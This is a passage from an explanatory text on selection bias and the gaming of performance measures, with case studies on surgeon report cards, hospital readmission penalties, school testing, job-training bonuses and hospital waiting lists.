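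*Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) gives the correction. Doctors examined one in ten of the people who tested negative, so each person examined counts as ten. That gives 30 ill and 810 healthy people among the negatives, and brings the estimates back to 70% and 90%. Wald's equation makes a similar correction by dividing the number of planes seen by the chance of seeing them. Wald had to work out that chance, whereas the doctors' records show what fraction of the negatives they examined.

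The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, the choice of whom to examine does not depend on who is ill. Doctors often break this assumption for good reasons. If they examine the negatives who still have symptoms, their 84 examinations might find 12 ill people instead of 3. Counting each ill person ten times would then give 120 ill people among the negatives, when there are only 30, and the corrected sensitivity would be 37%. Begg and Greenes's method can adjust for a reason like this only if it is on record, because the evaluator has to weight people with and without the symptoms separately.

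### Outcomes that never happen

A doctor could in principle go back and examine any patient who tested negative, but some decisions prevent the outcome altogether. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody will ever know whether that person would have missed a court date.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues asked how to tell whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges. Court records contain outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and an algorithm would release some whom judges jailed. Jailed defendants may well be riskier than released ones with similar files, because judges also respond to things that are not in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court. An analyst therefore can't safely fill the gap by assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike.

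Their solution, called *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, so that each judge gets about the same mix, and the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. To test the algorithm at a release rate of 80%, the evaluator removes the 100 of those 900 whom the algorithm rates riskiest. The remaining 800 all have recorded outcomes. If 60 of them missed a court date, the algorithm's failure rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. A stricter judge who released 80% and had 75 failures per 1,000 defendants did worse than the algorithm.

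The comparison counts a jailed defendant as a success, so a judge or an algorithm could normally score better by jailing more people. Neither gains an advantage that way here, because both release the same share of defendants.

Contraction needs random assignment, or something close to it, and a lenient judge with enough cases. It cannot test a release rate above that judge's rate of 90%. It also counts everyone the lenient judge jailed as jailed, though the algorithm might have released some of them. An organisation could use the method on triage nurses or content reviewers who take cases by rota, if some of them pass on many more than others. It could use the method on a single automatic filter only if it had run that filter at a looser setting in the past, because the method needs a more lenient set of decisions to start from.

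Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they turn down, and call attempts to solve it *reject inference*. One approach gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. Another predicts how each rejected applicant would have repaid, then trains the credit model on the predictions as if they were real outcomes. Hand and Henley (*Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*, 1993) argued that such methods cannot succeed without further assumptions or new information about the rejected applicants. The predictions are based on how accepted applicants repaid, so they cannot show whether the rejected ones were worse risks than their application forms suggested.

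The economist James Heckman developed a different approach, which models who stays in the sample together with how they perform. Carhart and colleagues tried this on their vanished funds and warned that the results could be badly off if the model of survival was wrong. They could look for such errors because they had found most of the missing returns, whereas a lender usually cannot find its missing outcomes.

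*Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses information from outside the data to estimate disease risk when doctors never tested some of the patients. It adds the known share of the population that has the disease, and assumes that only a limited set of patient characteristics leads doctors to depart from testing by risk. The paper shows that these constraints improve the estimates, and applies the method to cancer risk. The known share limits the possible estimates, as the count of planes did for Wald, because the estimates for tested and untested patients have to add up to it.

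### Limits that need no follow-up

An evaluator with no outside information can still calculate bounds on the true failure rate. In the earlier example, the check found 15 failures among 920 cases, and another 80 cases were diverted. If all 80 were successes, the overall failure rate would be 1.5%. If all 80 were failures, it would be 9.5%. The true rate must lie between these bounds, whatever the stage's reasons for diverting the cases.

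These are *worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski made the starting point of partial identification. Fe (2022) argues in *Gone with the Planes* that Wald's memoranda anticipated the idea, and they do contain a closely related method. When Wald had no information about where hits fall, he assumed that every part of the plane except one was invulnerable. Hits to that part must then have caused every loss, which gives the lowest chance of surviving a hit there that is consistent with the data.

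The distance between the bounds always equals the share of cases with no outcome, here 8 percentage points. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it, so a stage that diverts 8% of a million cases leaves the same gap as one that diverts 8% of a thousand. More data does reduce ordinary margins of error, which Wald also calculated. With 500 invented planes, he put the chance of surviving a hit between 80% and 91%, with 95% confidence, and 5,000 planes would have narrowed that range.

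Bounds this wide can still settle some questions. Suppose a rival stage sends all 1,000 of its similar cases to the check and 30 fail, a failure rate of 3%. The first stage reports 1.6%, but it is better than its rival only if fewer than 15 of its 80 diverted cases failed. That is doubtful, because the stage diverts hard cases, which fail 30% of the time in this example, so about 24 of the 80 would be expected to fail.

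The evaluator can narrow the range by making assumptions and stating them openly. If the diverted cases fail at least as often as the checked ones, the true failure rate is at least 1.6%, so the published score is the best possible case. If no more than half of the diverted cases fail, the true rate is at most 5.5%. Wald similarly assumed that each hit lowers a plane's chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%. In his example, this put the chance of surviving five hits between 9% and 15%.

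*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) presents a method for evaluating an algorithm when outcomes are recorded only for some cases, a problem known as selective labels. The analyst states how far the missing outcomes might differ, on average, from the recorded outcomes of similar cases, and the method gives a range for the algorithm's accuracy. A reader can then see how much of a result comes from the data and how much from the assumption. On records from a large Australian lender, different assumptions about the missing outcomes led to meaningfully different estimates of default risk.

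### Who controls the gap

Most corrections for missing data assume that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among cases with the same recorded information, those with missing outcomes are no different on average from the rest. Despite its name, this assumption allows some cases to be more likely to go missing than others. It held in the medical example, where doctors examined every positive but only a tenth of the negatives.

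The condition is plausible when a flood destroys one week's follow-up forms. It is doubtful when a bank rejects an applicant for a reason not recorded on the form, even though the bank doesn't intend to mislead anyone. When the party being scored also decides which outcomes go missing, we should expect nearly the opposite of the condition.

Suppose the hospital in the medical example earns a bonus for high sensitivity and chooses which 84 negatives to examine. If its staff can guess fairly well who is ill, they can pick 84 healthy people. The evaluator then counts each of them ten times and gets a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90%. The hospital examined as many people as before, so the evaluator can't detect the selection from its coverage, and the correction makes a false figure look carefully calculated. The weighting is safe when somebody else draws the 84 at random.

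Financial data have several gaps of this sort. Liang notes in *Hedge Funds: The Living and the Dead* that hedge funds choose whether to report to databases. A manager may stop reporting because returns are poor, or because the fund is full and no longer needs publicity, so it can be unclear whether a database overstates or understates returns. Hendricks and colleagues describe managers who run several funds for a closed group of investors, open those with excellent records to the public, and tend to discontinue the rest. An AI developer can similarly test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best leaderboard result.

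Managers can also change a fund's stated objective so that it is compared with weaker rivals. Earlier research had found that some do this, and that it raised the fund's relative performance for the previous year by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Carhart and colleagues found a gain of only 0.61 points in their own data, too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that, of the 725 vanished funds, 417 had merged into other funds and only 14 had left the data by choice without merging or closing, usually because the manager asked for removal. A merger needs the shareholders' approval and may be good for them, but it also removes a weak record from any list of surviving funds.

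Worst-case bounds hold however the stage chooses the missing cases, but they require an accurate count of those cases. Suppose half of the 80 diverted cases fail, which makes the true rate 5.5%, but the stage reports diverting only 30. With 920 checked cases and 30 reported missing, the evaluator calculates bounds of 1.6% and 4.7%, which exclude the true rate. Wald could trust his total because the planes that went into combat were counted separately from those that came back. A pipeline likewise needs somebody other than the stage to record the cases that arrive there.

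## Before-and-after studies in surgery, schools and job training

Worst-case bounds show how wrong a score could be, but not whether the score led anyone to divert cases. To find that out, researchers check whether behaviour changes when a score is introduced. Most use *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change among people who became subject to the score and subtracts the change over the same period among people who did not. If surgeons' patients become 5% healthier in a state that scores its surgeons and 1% healthier in states that do not, the estimated effect of scoring is 4 percentage points.

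The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new drug, but not the effect of an event that happened at the same time and affected only the scored group. Most disputes over these studies are about such events or about who belongs in the comparison.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

Bevan and Hood had only anecdotes of surgeons turning away high-risk patients, but American records allow a proper test. In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon rates that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons know things about their patients that the databases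 don't record. For example, the adjustment might account for diabetes but not its severity, so a surgeon could improve an adjusted death rate by avoiding patients with severe diabetes.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for evidence of surgeons turning patients away in records from 1987 to 1994 held by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older Americans. Data on bypass patients alone would leave out anyone the surgeons refused, so the researchers also followed 1.77 million heart attack patients. Some of these patients need a bypass, but they come to hospital as emergencies whether or not a surgeon is willing to operate on them.

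The researchers measured illness by hospital spending on each patient in the year before. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7% for bypass patients in the two report-card states and hardly changed elsewhere. For heart attack patients it rose by 8% to 9% in both groups of states, so the people who might need surgery had not become healthier. After allowing for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the report cards lowered the severity of illness among bypass patients by about 4% to 5%.

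Much of this came from adding easy cases. Heart attack patients in the two states became more likely to have a bypass within a year, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the bypass rate barely changed when Dranove and colleagues compared the two states with the whole country, but fell by about one percentage point when they compared them only with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. The evidence that surgeons operated on a larger number of healthy people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they refused bypasses to sick ones, though either change would lower a death rate.

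Sicker patients' chance of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon, also fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on a base of 8.8%, even though the report cards did not cover it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about all invasive procedures for very ill people. Among sicker patients, heart failure readmissions rose by about 2 points on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point on a base of 5.5%. Healthier patients had slightly fewer heart failure readmissions. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

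Part of the movement looks like honest triage. After the report cards, heart attack patients at teaching hospitals were sicker on average, and patients within each hospital were more alike, as one would expect if severe cases were going to the hospitals best able to treat them. But sorting patients takes time, and doctors in the two states became less likely to start any of the three main procedures within a day of admission.

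The main threat to these findings is that only two states had report cards of this kind. If heart care in New York and Pennsylvania was already changing for some other reason, the estimated effect of the report cards would include that change. When the researchers allowed the two states a separate trend, the shift in surgery and the harm to sicker patients remained. Both also remained when the three neighbouring states were the comparison, although the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. The data cover at most the first four years, so they do not show whether surgeons improved later or weak ones left.

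### Why the New York studies found the opposite

Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, tested the complaint that report cards were driving patients out of the state. According to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*, they found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in other states fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992, and that elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. They also estimated that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 0.7 points more in New York than in other states. Omoigui and colleagues had reported in 1996 that more high-risk patients were leaving New York for surgery, but their study covered only patients who came to the Cleveland Clinic, not those who stayed in New York.

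Peterson's and Dranove's results on access are compatible. Both teams found that more heart attack patients had bypasses. Peterson and colleagues treated this as evidence that access had not suffered, but the average for all elderly patients can rise even if fewer severe cases get surgery, as long as surgeons take on enough mild ones. Dranove and colleagues split the patients by severity and found the increase only in the healthier group.

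The studies disagree about deaths because they use different denominators. When Dranove and colleagues applied the earlier method to their own data and counted only patients who had surgery, they too found a large improvement.

| Patients counted | Estimated effect of report cards on deaths within a year |
|---|---|
| Everyone who had a bypass | Down 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Everyone who had a heart attack | Up 0.45 points, at the edge of statistical significance |
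| Heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before | Up 0.35 or 0.82 points, only the second of them significant |

Dranove and colleagues concluded that the death rate after surgery fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. The table supports this but does not prove it, because only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had just had a heart attack. The first row therefore includes many people who are not in the other two, and surgery may have become safer for them. It is safer to conclude that a fall in deaths among people who had surgery is weak evidence of better care for heart patients as a whole.

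### Readmissions and observation stays

The largest body of evidence concerns a penalty on American hospitals. A March 2010 law created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which since October 2012 has cut Medicare payments to hospitals where unusually many patients are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum cut was initially 1% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3%.

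A hospital can also keep a patient "under observation," often in the same ward and with the same staff, and bill for the stay as outpatient care. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* explains that a return counts as a readmission only if the hospital billed both stays as inpatient care. Billing the second stay as observation therefore keeps it out of the readmission count, while billing the first that way removes the patient from the denominator, so that no later return can count. An observation stay also does not entitle the patient to Medicare cover for a nursing facility afterwards.

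Zuckerman (2016) tested whether hospitals were relabelling readmissions as observation stays, using 7.2 million hospital stays for the penalised conditions at 3,387 hospitals between 2007 and 2015. Readmissions for those conditions fell from 21.5% to 17.8%, with the steepest fall just after the law passed. Observation stays within 30 days of discharge rose from 2.6% to 4.7%, but they had been rising at nearly the same pace before the law, and they rose almost as much for conditions that carried no penalty, from 2.5% to 4.2%. If hospitals were relabelling stays, those with the largest fall in readmissions should have had the largest rise in observation stays, but the correlation between the two changes was close to zero, at −0.03.

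That correlation is weaker evidence than a sample of 2,936 hospitals would suggest. All of them had relevant patients in both April 2010 and October 2012, but the average hospital had only about 25 a month, so one extra readmission would move its monthly rate by four points. Random variation of that size pulls a correlation towards zero, so a modest amount of swapping could have gone undetected.

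Woolhandler, Himmelstein and colleagues (2016), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, disputed the conclusion that the fall in readmissions was unrelated to the rise in observation stays. They pointed out that readmissions had fallen by 3.7 points while observation stays rose by 2.1. If every extra observation stay had replaced a readmission, relabelling would account for more than half of the improvement. The totals are not enough to establish whether that happened, or whether the penalty was the reason.

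Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, counted every return, including emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home. Across 3 million stays from 2012 to 2015, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges each month. Emergency visits rose by 0.023 and observation stays by 0.022, so total returns rose by about one per 100 discharges over the whole period. Deaths within 30 days did not change significantly. The study has no comparison group and starts almost two years after the law passed, so it cannot establish why the official figure improved while total returns increased. Some of the change may have been good for patients, if those who came back were less ill and did not need admission.

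### Counting the first stay as well

All these studies included only patients whose first stay was inpatient. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, added patients whose first stay was under observation. They used a sample of 8.9 million hospital stays and compared the penalised conditions with others whose readmission rates had moved in parallel before the law. The table gives the change in percentage points from the period before the law to the period after penalties began.

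| What counts as a readmission | Penalised conditions | Other conditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient return after an inpatient stay (the official rule) | −1.48 | −1.13 | −0.35 |
| Inpatient or observation return after an inpatient stay | −0.72 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| Inpatient or observation return after either kind of stay | −0.66 | −0.76 | +0.10 |

Counting observation stays cuts the improvement for the penalised conditions by more than half, from 1.48 points to 0.66. The last column gives the estimated effect of the penalty itself. The penalty appears to have prevented about 40,000 hospital stays a year under the official rule, but under the fullest count its effect cannot be distinguished from chance.

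The middle row shows that the estimated effect disappears mainly because of the first stays, not the returns. Among the unpenalised conditions, observation grew from 14% to 21% of all stays, and patients who leave observation come back less often than those who leave an inpatient bed. As hospitals relabelled these stays, the official measure probably dropped many patients who were unlikely to return from the comparison group, which would have kept that group's readmission rate up and made the penalised conditions look better by comparison. This cannot be the full explanation, because Sabbatini and colleagues got nearly the same result when they compared only with conditions where observation was rare. They also found that readmissions fell by about half a point more at hospitals exempt from the penalty than at those subject to it.

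Besides observation stays, another source of error was a change in Medicare claims. During the same years, Medicare began accepting 25 diagnoses on each claim instead of nine, so patients looked sicker on paper and their adjusted readmission rates fell. Sabbatini and colleagues cite several studies that attribute half or more of the early decline to this change.

### Whether the penalty caused the relabelling

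*Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team, examined whether the penalty had increased the use of observation. Across 7.2 million stays, the share under observation rose from 2.2% to 4.0% for the penalised conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for others. After penalties began, it grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for the penalised conditions. The pattern was no different at hospitals that had received penalties than at those that had not.

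Wright and colleagues think payment audits are a likelier cause. Medicare's auditors were looking for short inpatient stays that hospitals should have billed as observation, and in 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments of all kinds. Readmission penalties for the 2022 financial year came to $521 million. Relabelling a stay can cost a hospital more than 75% of the payment for it, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of a hospital's revenue from Medicare patients. In the theory's terms, *k* was usually larger than the gain from a better score.

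This argument is strong against wholesale relabelling by hospitals, but weaker against selective relabelling by a hospital close to a penalty, which might need to relabel only a few returns. A return counts only if it happens within 30 days of discharge. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals that had escaped penalties used significantly more observation for heart failure patients just before that cutoff than just after it. Audits and medical progress do not explain a difference between the two sides of an administrative deadline. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a study of the length of observation stays, also raises the possibility that some hospitals shift patients more than others, which a national average would hide.

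Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty failed. In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, Gupta (2021) compared hospitals that faced stronger and weaker incentives under the penalty rules. He found that hospitals' responses to the penalty accounted for two-thirds of the fall in readmissions and for a decrease in deaths from heart attacks, and he attributed about half to better care. In an earlier draft, he describes the other mechanism he examined, a change in which patients hospitals chose to admit. Gupta's comparison can detect an improvement that a hospital made for all its patients, which a comparison between conditions would miss. Sabbatini and colleagues' comparison with exempt hospitals can also detect this, but the exempt group includes small rural hospitals and federal ones, which may have changed for other reasons.

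The evidence now gives some confidence that the official figures overstated the improvement and that the penalty was at most a minor cause of the growth in observation. Researchers still disagree about whether the penalty reduced returns to hospital at all.

Recent work supports the point about measurement. *Trends in Preventable Hospitalization Rates for Children* (2025) found that avoidable admissions of children fell sharply in six states, but the falls shrank or reversed when the researchers added observation stays. In Wisconsin, observation rose from 13% of children's stays in 2012 to 43% in 2019. A penalty on the care of Medicare patients over 65 gives hospitals no direct reason to relabel children's stays, so the rise supports the view that other causes were involved. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee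 and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,633 returns to one Wisconsin medical network between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 19.8% were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays, so the penalty formula would have missed more than a quarter of the returns. The study does not break the figures down by year, so it does not show whether that share is growing.

In its 2024 request for comment, *Advancing Patient Safety and Outcomes Across the Hospital Quality Programs*, the federal agency that runs Medicare (CMS) expressed concern that its programmes did not account for enough of the patients who return to emergency departments or observation. Its measures of "excess days in acute care" already included both, but a hospital's results on them did not affect its pay. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) summarises the agency's latest rule, which adds readmissions after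 sepsis to the penalty from the 2030 financial year. The rule also adds an excess-days measure for diabetes, but in the separate programme that pays hospitals for reporting data.

### Pupils who miss the test

A school that the state judges by its average test score has a similar choice about whom to count. In *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, Figlio (2006) used disciplinary records from several Florida school districts in the four years around the introduction of high-stakes tests. He compared the two pupils suspended in each of 41,803 incidents where both had test scores from the previous year, which removes many differences between offences. Schools gave the lower-scoring pupil the longer suspension throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the test dates, and only in the grades that took the tests.

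The extra comparisons make this one of the more convincing designs in the field. If the weaker pupil was often more to blame or had a worse disciplinary record, that would explain a gap in suspension length, but it would not easily explain why the gap widened in test season and only for pupils due to sit the test. The study measures the length of suspensions and does not by itself show how much the absences raised a school's average.

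In the 1990s, Texas rated schools on pass rates for all pupils and for several ethnic and income groups. The state left out pupils whom schools had exempted, for instance because they were in special education. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, worked out how much exemptions in each group could help a school's rating. They could help a lot if the group's pass rate was just below the threshold for a better rating, but not if it was far above. Cullen and Reback then compared changes in exemption rates between groups within the same school, and between schools as the rules changed. They found that schools exempted more pupils where the incentive was stronger, to what they called a moderate degree. Their method can detect strategic exemptions but not count them all, because it could miss a school that exempted weak pupils from every group equally.

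Jacob (2005) studied Chicago's accountability policy of 1996–97 in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*. Mathematics and reading scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large cities in the Midwest. But schools placed more pupils in special education and made more of them repeat a year when the policy did not yet require it. Teachers spent less time on science and social studies, which carried lower stakes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state test with little at stake, so their higher scores did not reflect a general gain in skill.

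A school under pressure may place a weak pupil in special education to remove the pupil from its average, or because it has finally noticed that the pupil needs help. The records look the same in both cases, so it is hard to classify a placement as diversion. The city-wide rise in placements that Jacob found may include both kinds.

### When a trainee counts as finished

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, the American government funded local agencies to train poor and unemployed people, and paid bonuses that depended partly on how many trainees had a job when they left the programme. The agencies could choose, within limits, when to record that a trainee had left. An agency could record the exit at once if the trainee had a job when training ended, or keep the person enrolled for up to 90 days in case they found one. The choice of date could change the agency's score without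 changing anybody's training, much as a late decision to admit a patient changes an English hospital's score.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed trainees' exits from the programme to increase their awards. The awards depended on results for a whole year, so an agency also had reason to end jobless trainees' enrolment in a year when they would not cost it a bonus. The study related this gaming to the effect of training on people's earnings and concluded that it made the programme less effective at its real purpose. That conclusion is uncertain because agencies that manipulate dates may also differ in other ways, including how well they train people.

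Training centres could also choose whom to enrol. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, confirmed that centres responded to performance standards, but found that the gains or losses from cream-skimming were small. This was because trainees' employment and wages soon after leaving were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to how much the training helped them in the long run. A centre that picked applicants likely to find work was therefore not reliably picking either those who would benefit most or those who would benefit least.

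Staff may not follow the incentive at all. Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied admissions at one centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, and found that case workers favoured applicants with poor prospects, even though this was likely to hurt the centre's figures. One centre cannot show how common this was, but the finding is a reminder that *k* includes the reluctance of people who took the job to help the hardest cases.

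### Motives and missing people

These comparisons cannot identify motives, because different motives can produce the same shift in the records. Dranove and colleagues give several reasons a surgeon might avoid very ill patients after a report card appears. The surgeon may know that the risk adjustment is too small. A weak surgeon's results may look normal only on easy cases, and a good surgeon may fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation.

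Surveys of doctors give only limited evidence about whether report cards affect which patients surgeons accept. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found that report cards had little effect on decisions.

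The comparisons also work only if the diverted people appear somewhere in the data. Dranove and colleagues could measure harm to sicker patients because a heart attack put them in Medicare's records before any surgeon decided whether to operate. The other three-quarters of elderly bypass patients usually reached a surgeon through a referral. If a cardiologist stopped referring someone with severe chest pain because no surgeon would accept the risk, that person was in neither of the groups the researchers followed.

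## Audits and inquiries into hospital waiting times

Medicare's records did not include patients whom every surgeon refused before referral, but a hospital usually keeps some record of the patients it puts off, such as a referral letter or an ambulance log. Auditors who visit the hospital can compare those documents with the official figures. They visit few hospitals, though, and often only after a complaint, so their findings are better evidence that diversion happened than of how common it was.

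Auditors have plenty to check in waiting times, because a hospital that records its own waits decides when each patient's clock starts and stops and who is on the list in between.

### Star ratings and what lay behind them

From 2001 to 2005, the English government gave hospital trusts an annual rating of zero to three stars, in which waiting-time targets carried the most weight. A trust that failed the key targets could be given zero stars, in which case the government publicly named it as failing and its chief executive might lose their job. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue that the ratings were effective because they threatened trusts' reputations.

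The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed in A&E for more than four hours. By spring 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were coming. In 1999–2000, some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Three years later, after a 75% target had become part of the ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

Bevan and Hood present these results alongside evidence of gaming. Inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts, and the distribution of the recorded times was part of the evidence. Normally, the number of responses falls unevenly with each extra minute. The suspect trusts had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that somebody had changed times between eight and nine minutes to bring them within the eight-minute limit.

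That was tampering, but the same target also made diversion possible. It covered only "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls that trusts put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Differences in how ill people are can hardly explain a range that wide, though the range does not prove that anyone graded calls with the target in mind. Some patients in urgent need did get a lower priority than less serious cases in category A. There were also strong allegations that trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. This would improve the average while leaving every call in the denominator, but rural patients would wait longer.

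In A&E, lengths of stay also peaked at the four-hour limit, though much less sharply. That peak is ambiguous, because staff can produce one honestly by hurrying to finish before a deadline. Surveys by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, found that hospitals widely brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when officials measured their performance. Those hospitals may really have treated A&E patients faster that week, but people waiting for operations had to wait longer, and the four-hour figure does not include them.

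Family doctors had their own target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Tony Blair, then prime minister, that because of this target many practices refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. A patient who wanted an appointment the following week had to ring back then, and the wait in between did not appear in any figures.

Auditors found altered waiting lists at nine trusts, three of which had been altering them for about three years or more. Four trusts identified the problem themselves, but the other five cases emerged only after pressure from outsiders. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England at the time, followed up with spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Most of the trusts with wrong figures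 may therefore have been careless rather than dishonest, although dishonesty is harder to prove.

Incident forms revealed the 25 cases of lost vision at the eye clinic that postponed follow-up appointments. Staff filled in these forms for all patients, including those without a target. The waiting-time figures for new patients had improved, and even a careful audit of them could not have revealed the harm.

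From such studies, Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed the targets. The lower figure matches the three trusts out of 41 and the upper figure matches the third of ambulance trusts, so the range reflects the difference between two targets more than uncertainty about one. Nobody systematically audited the performance data, even though much of it came from the organisations whose ratings depended on it. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and note that a suspicious reader might think the government preferred not to check the data.

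### Whether patients really waited less

Patient surveys provide an independent check on official waiting times. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96% of A&E patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported being seen that quickly. The gap could arise because patients misremember how long they waited, or because hospitals performed better in the weeks when officials measured them.

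The figure in the same survey two years earlier was 69%. If patients' memories were equally unreliable in both years, the eight-point rise is evidence that stays did get shorter. The official figure rose by about 18 points between 2002 and the spring of 2004. The periods do not match exactly, but the comparison suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than the official figures showed.

Bevan answers critics of the targets by comparing England with the rest of the United Kingdom, where governments set targets but did not publish star ratings. By the end of March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. These three countries had generally not improved since 2000. Bevan and Hamblin add that only England met the eight-minute ambulance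 target, and that the other countries missed it by enough that their services would have been publicly rated as failing under the English rules.

This difference-in-differences argument has one weakness. English managers had more reason to manipulate their figures than managers elsewhere, so part of the gap between countries could reflect less honest reporting in England. Gaming is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. To lift a trust from 40% to 70% by recording times of between eight and nine minutes as under eight, three calls in ten would have to fall within that one minute. Bevan and Hood conclude that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knows how much of them gaming offset.

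Bevan and Hamblin think the alternative to public pressure is worse. They describe an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, in which researchers publicised the quality ratings of one group, gave a second group its ratings privately and gave a third group no ratings. The first group made significantly greater efforts to improve. Managers of its poorly rated hospitals acted because they worried about their reputations, even though patients did not move to better hospitals. Private measurement gave managers less reason to improve, though presumably also less reason to game the ratings.

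### The veterans' hospital in Phoenix

At a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, investigators measured how far official waits differed from real ones for individual patients, which the surveys and comparisons in England could only suggest. Whistleblowers had alleged that about 40 veterans died while waiting for appointments there, and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs published an interim report in May 2014 and a final one in August.

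The hospital was supposed to put new patients without an appointment on an electronic waiting list. The investigators found about 1,400 veterans on the list and another 1,700 who were waiting for a first primary care appointment but were not on it. More than half of the people waiting were therefore missing from the list, and their official waits had not begun. By August, the investigators had identified over 3,500 veterans who were not on the official list, many of them on unofficial lists.

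They also took a sample of 226 veterans who had received a first appointment and worked out each one's real wait.

| For the same 226 veterans | Reported by the hospital | Found by the investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

This evidence is unusually direct because both columns describe the same people, so it needs no comparison group or adjustment for illness. The managers also stood to gain because waiting times counted in the appraisals that influenced their awards and pay.

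The evidence on deaths is less clear. The investigators reviewed the records of 3,409 veterans and found 28 who experienced clinically significant delays because of problems with access or scheduling. Six of the 28 died. Another 17 patients received poor care for reasons unrelated to scheduling, and 14 of them died. The inspector general could not conclusively assert that the lack of timely care caused any of the deaths. This left the allegation unproven but did not clear the hospital, because medical records often cannot establish whether a very ill patient who died after a long delay would have survived with timely care.

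### The gap in England's waiting list

The current argument in England is about how patients leave the waiting list, rather than about patients being kept off it, as happened in Phoenix. Under the NHS standard, 92% of people on the list for planned hospital care should have waited no more than 18 weeks. The clock starts at referral and stops when treatment starts, or when the wait ends for another accepted reason, such as a decision not to treat. The list counts "pathways", each of which is one person's wait for one kind of care, so someone waiting for two clinics appears twice.

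Each month, hospitals report how many pathways began, how many ended and how many remain. These figures should balance like a bank statement, but they do not. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* gives the formula for the difference:

unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

If a hospital starts the month with 1,000 pathways, adds 300 and completes 250, it should have 1,050 left. If it reports 1,010, there were 40 unreported removals.

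Many of these removals have ordinary explanations. Hospitals must submit each month's figures by the 13th working day of the next month and may report only completions from that month. If a clerk discovers in June that a patient had surgery in March, the patient disappears from June's list without appearing among June's completions. The hospital can correct March's figure later, but may not. Patients who miss their first appointment can also leave the list without a completion, as can duplicate records. When a hospital stops reporting for a while to install new software, any change in its list during the break also becomes part of the difference.

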